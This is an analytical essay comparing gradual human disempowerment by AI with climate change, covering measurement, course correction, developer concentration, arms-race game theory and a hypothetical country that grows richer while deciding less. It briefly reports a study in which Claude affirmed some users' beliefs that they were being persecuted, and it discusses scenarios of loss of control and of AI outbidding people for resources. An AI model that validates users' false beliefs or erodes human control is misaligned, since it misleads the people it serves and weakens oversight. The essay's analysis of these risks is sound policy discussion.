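Better statistics wouldn't remove this problem, because people disagree about what influence is. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that any assessment involves judging which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people might keep control of what they care about without directly controlling AI. For example, an airline passenger chooses the destination but doesn't fly the plane. If that is right, people could make a smaller share of decisions without losing anything important.

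*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, for patterns that could weaken a user's own judgement, such as Claude confirming their belief that others were persecuting them. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but conversations with the potential for this kind of harm became more common over time. Repeating the study every year would help track personal dependence, but it would not show whether a government had handed its welfare system to AI.

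Climate scientists also have a well-tested theory, whereas experts still dispute whether people will lose their influence to AI at all. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of gradual loss include feedback that makes the loss worse but none that slows it. He expects workers and voters to resist, and Europe, China and the United States to take different paths. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on AI. He thinks the mere expectation of very advanced AI could provoke a "social singularity", an upheaval that redirects AI's development.

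The textile workers are an awkward example for Jedlička, because they lost, and he accepts that their revolt had mostly short-lived effects. He also concedes that societies' past success in correcting course doesn't guarantee that they will manage it with AI. His critique is a good reason to doubt that people would give up their influence quietly, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they would win.

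*Global warming and artificial intelligence*, a chapter that compares the two, argues against drawing too sharp a contrast, since both involve deep uncertainty and things nobody can know in advance. That is true of the damage warming will do, but the warming so far has been measured. Still, measurement was not decisive for climate policy. Governments signed the 1992 treaty before they had proof, and thirty years of better data did not close the emissions gap.

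The lack of an index of human influence probably matters less for persuading people than for holding them to an agreement. A carbon tax is charged per tonne of emissions, and a law to protect human influence would need something equally countable. This makes a response to AI harder, although governments could regulate a stand-in, such as the computing power that companies use to train models.

### Correcting mistakes later

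Warming leaves people able to change course. Washington State's voters rejected a carbon price twice, then voted to keep one that the legislature had introduced. The delay added carbon dioxide that will stay in the air for centuries, but nobody lost the right to vote. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI could damage people's ability to change course. They argue that South Korea and Taiwan became democracies partly because their authoritarian governments had needed to invest in education and the rule of law. A government that could staff its offices and police with AI would have less need to make those investments, and might be able to break up protests before they grew.

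*Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, concludes that governments must pass such a tax before they lose their reasons to look after citizens. *How to Count AIs* (2026) takes the calmer view that people will keep the power to vote and could use it to ban AI from critical sectors or limit the growth of AI-run companies that haven't earned trust. But voting can lose its effect if the politicians people elect depend on AI to draft, explain and enforce the law.

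Climate damage can weaken states too. A government that keeps rebuilding after floods has less to spend on anything else, and a low-lying island state may lose much of its land. A contributor to *The most important climate change uncertainty*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts that this would make societies collapse. The contributor considers the link between warming and war speculative, and thinks a rich country could easily defend itself against starving refugees. This argument is grim, and it addresses collapse, which is much worse than the weakening described above.

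A more important difference is where the damage falls. Warming is most likely to cripple poor countries that emit little, while China, the United States and the EU would probably keep governments capable of cutting emissions. AI would probably weaken citizens' influence first in the countries that use it most, including those best placed to regulate it. In this respect, the loss of influence is harder to prevent than warming is to limit, because people may not get the repeated attempts that climate policy has needed.

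### Few builders and many users

Billions of people burn fossil fuels, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI. *Notes from the other existential risk*, by a writer who has spent most of their career on climate change, suggests that this might make AI the easier problem to address. The companies also depend on scarce chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of those chips.

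However, most fossil fuels come from a small number of producers, even though billions of people use them. The Carbon Majors database traces about 80 per cent of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement between 2016 and 2022 to 57 companies and states. Governments found it hard to restrain these producers, partly because many are state-owned. Having a small number of producers therefore helps only if someone has the power and the will to regulate them.

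The number of AI developers may not stay small. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) describes AI development as spread across tens of firms and countries, and recommends norms of responsible behaviour over attempts to control it tightly. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) notes that nuclear fission needs rare materials, whereas an AI model spreads cheaply once its developer releases the weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. A regulator can't recall a model that thousands of people have copied. Open models weaken the bottleneck but don't remove it, because running a capable model for millions of customers still takes a lot of chips.

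Although only a few companies train the models, people lose influence when millions of employers, officials and customers hand decisions over to AI. The small number of companies makes it easier to prevent a disaster involving one very powerful model, but it does much less to prevent a gradual loss of influence unless governments restrict the supply of AI as a whole. That would mean giving up many of its benefits.

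### AI's benefits without the harm

*Notes from the other existential risk* remarks that restraint is harder to argue for with AI than with fossil fuels, which nobody ever claimed would cure cancer. This undersells fossil fuels, which have heated homes and powered hospitals for generations. But most of those benefits don't depend on burning anything, since a kettle boils just as well on solar power as on coal. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) likewise counts available substitutes among the reasons for the Montreal Protocol's success.

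With AI, the benefit and the harm often come from the same act. If a hospital treats more patients because AI allocates beds faster than a manager could, the gain comes from the manager no longer deciding. Some uses avoid this, such as a program that predicts a protein's shape and leaves researchers to decide what to do with the prediction. But a government would struggle to confine AI to such uses. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to sacrifice value, and the more value a limit sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to evade it. They also say nobody has a compelling vision of how highly capable AI could fit into society while people keep meaningful influence.

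Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* (2023) doubted that safe AI would ever beat unsafe AI on economic grounds. Customers do pay for reliability, since no company wants an assistant that deletes its files. But reliable AI could speed up the loss of human influence, because people hand more work to systems they trust.

Having a cheap substitute may matter less than it seems. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that the world already has the technology to deal with climate change, and that the remaining barriers are social, economic and political. Dahlgren, in *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, also suspects that climate change and AI safety are both mainly policy problems. She quotes Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who thinks a known list of about 40 measures would probably remove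 much of the risk from misaligned AI. But nobody has a comparable list for the loss of human influence to AI that does what its owners want. And cheap solar power hasn't solved climate change, but without it China's emissions would probably still be rising quickly.

Restraint does have one practical advantage with AI. Second Thoughts points out that red tape would slow AI down, whereas it now mostly obstructs clean energy. Residents can delay AI by blocking a data centre, just as they delay climate policy by blocking a wind farm. Second Thoughts also calls the cost of AI safety trivial next to the trillions needed to replace the world's energy equipment. That may be true of research and testing, but keeping people in charge of decisions that AI could make better would mean giving up whatever AI would have added, and this loss would grow as AI improved. The lack of a substitute for AI therefore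 makes a response harder overall than it is for climate change.

### A prize for the leader

Coal helped make Britain the leading industrial and naval power of the nineteenth century, but no country now expects to dominate others by emitting the most carbon dioxide. Countries can gain more by leading in clean technology. China makes over 80 per cent of the world's solar panels, according to *Notes from the other existential risk*.

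The blogger act65 (2025) argues in *Why AGI is not like climate change* that AI offers defectors a much larger prize than climate change does. Game theorists call the free rider's problem a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, which is milder, each side defects only for fear of being left behind. Act65 expects climate change to become a stag hunt as damage accumulates and countries deal with each other repeatedly, though the American exits from the Paris Agreement suggest that this is not happening quickly. With artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could match people at most intellectual work, the prize might not shrink and the race might have only one round. A leader who believes in the prize has reason to defect even if that belief is wrong.

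The strongest reply, also from Act65, is that the leader gets the prize only if it can control what it builds. Suppose a country values winning with its AI under control at 4, joint restraint at 3, a rival's controlled victory at 1 and losing control at 0. If its rival holds back, racing is worth 4 times the chance of keeping control, which beats restraint only if that chance is above 75 per cent. Below that, two countries that trust each other to hold back will both do so. A country that expects its rival to race will usually race too, unless a two-sided race makes losing control much more likely.

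*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) makes a similar argument about superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. It argues that racing makes strategic sense only if the winner gains a decisive military advantage, which is also when the risks of war and loss of control are highest. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that racing makes opponents more likely to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) treats the size of the winner's advantage as a variable in its model of two states, which seems sensible because nobody has yet won such a race.

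Most organisations that adopt AI are not competing for a prize of this kind. They gain a cost advantage that lasts until their competitors adopt it too, much as a factory saves money by not cleaning up its waste. Belief in the prize makes it harder to slow the development of the most advanced AI, especially for the United States and China. It has less influence on how fast everyone else adopts AI, although governments that think they are in a race will be reluctant to discourage adoption.

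### Whether speed helps

Faster change gives governments less time to build support for a policy. Clean-energy subsidies seem to take years to create groups that will defend them. A law to preserve human influence might take as long to gain that kind of support, and by then many organisations could depend on AI.

Fast-moving harm could also be easier to notice and to blame on somebody. A voluntary White House accord followed the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 within three months. The first climate treaty came four years after James Hansen's Senate testimony, though it was legally binding.

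Chatham House compared earlier crises to see when a shock leads to better rules. Governments brought in sweeping reforms after the 2008 financial crash. Every major economy had suffered, officials understood how the panic spread, and central banks already had the means to act. The 2017 WannaCry attack infected more than 200,000 computers in a day. Britain reorganised its response to cyber emergencies, but little changed internationally. Covid-19 killed millions, but countries disagreed about its origin and whom to blame, and they built no strong international system for the next such threat.

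*Notes from the other existential risk* similarly warns against waiting for a crisis, because floods and hurricanes did not produce climate action in proportion to the problem. Its author adopts the writer Roman Krznaric's view that rapid change requires a disruptive movement and ready-to-use ideas as well as a crisis. The author thinks AI governance has ideas but not yet a broad movement.

A gradual loss of influence would meet few of Chatham House's conditions. It would enrich some people while weakening others, and the two groups would argue about the cause. It might not produce a crisis. An AI model can improve a great deal in a few months, while the habit of deferring to it spreads over years, so the law could fall far behind without a single event to alarm voters. The speed of AI progress may therefore help people respond to AI accidents but make it harder to respond to a gradual loss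 of influence.

### Richer every year and deciding less

In a hypothetical country, AI raises incomes by 4 per cent a year, so people are more than twice as rich after 20 years. Crime falls and hospitals improve. Elections take place on schedule, but ministers rely on AI to write laws and judge whether those laws work, and companies rely on it to invest. Each year, fewer decisions would change if the public wanted something different.

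Some people would consider this a good bargain. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) agrees that growth makes people cheap to satisfy, but points out that they will still need some land, food and energy however much technology improves, and AI could outbid them for these. It also argues that AI gains less from trading with people as it depends on them less, and eventually gains nothing. Laws that still bound AI at that point would protect people, but people would have little leverage to keep those laws in force.

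Some oil states resemble this country. *Position* says that Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live on oil revenue and that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are high-income countries. They are relevant because many of their citizens have lived comfortably for decades with little say over who governs them. But these citizens never had much say to lose, so their experience doesn't show how people would react to losing it.

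Several climate findings suggest that the imaginary country would do little. Voters in Milan and Ontario reacted against losses they could see, and in the imaginary country the remedy would cause the most visible losses. A party that wanted people to make more decisions might have to campaign for slower growth, which would be about as unpopular as a carbon tax. AI companies would also be better organised than citizens, as Olson's argument implies.

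Sharma and colleagues found that users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them. The ratings were for individual conversations rather than for how a country is governed, but they suggest that people may not object at the moment they give up a decision.

Jedlička would expect more resistance, citing reactance theory, which predicts that people who feel a freedom is under threat will try to restore it. The Luddites of 1811 feared for their livelihoods, so they are a poor guide to how people would react in a country where everyone is comfortable. Hollywood's writers are a closer match, but they too were partly protecting their pay.

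Ontario's wind-farm law overrode local councils, so the response to it is the closest climate evidence on how people react to losing a say. Leah Stokes found a backlash only near turbines, so perhaps people objected to the turbines more than to the loss of local control. But her method could not have detected resentment that was equally strong across the province. The law also didn't make most residents richer in return for their say, so even this case can't predict how people would respond to the bargain in the imaginary country.
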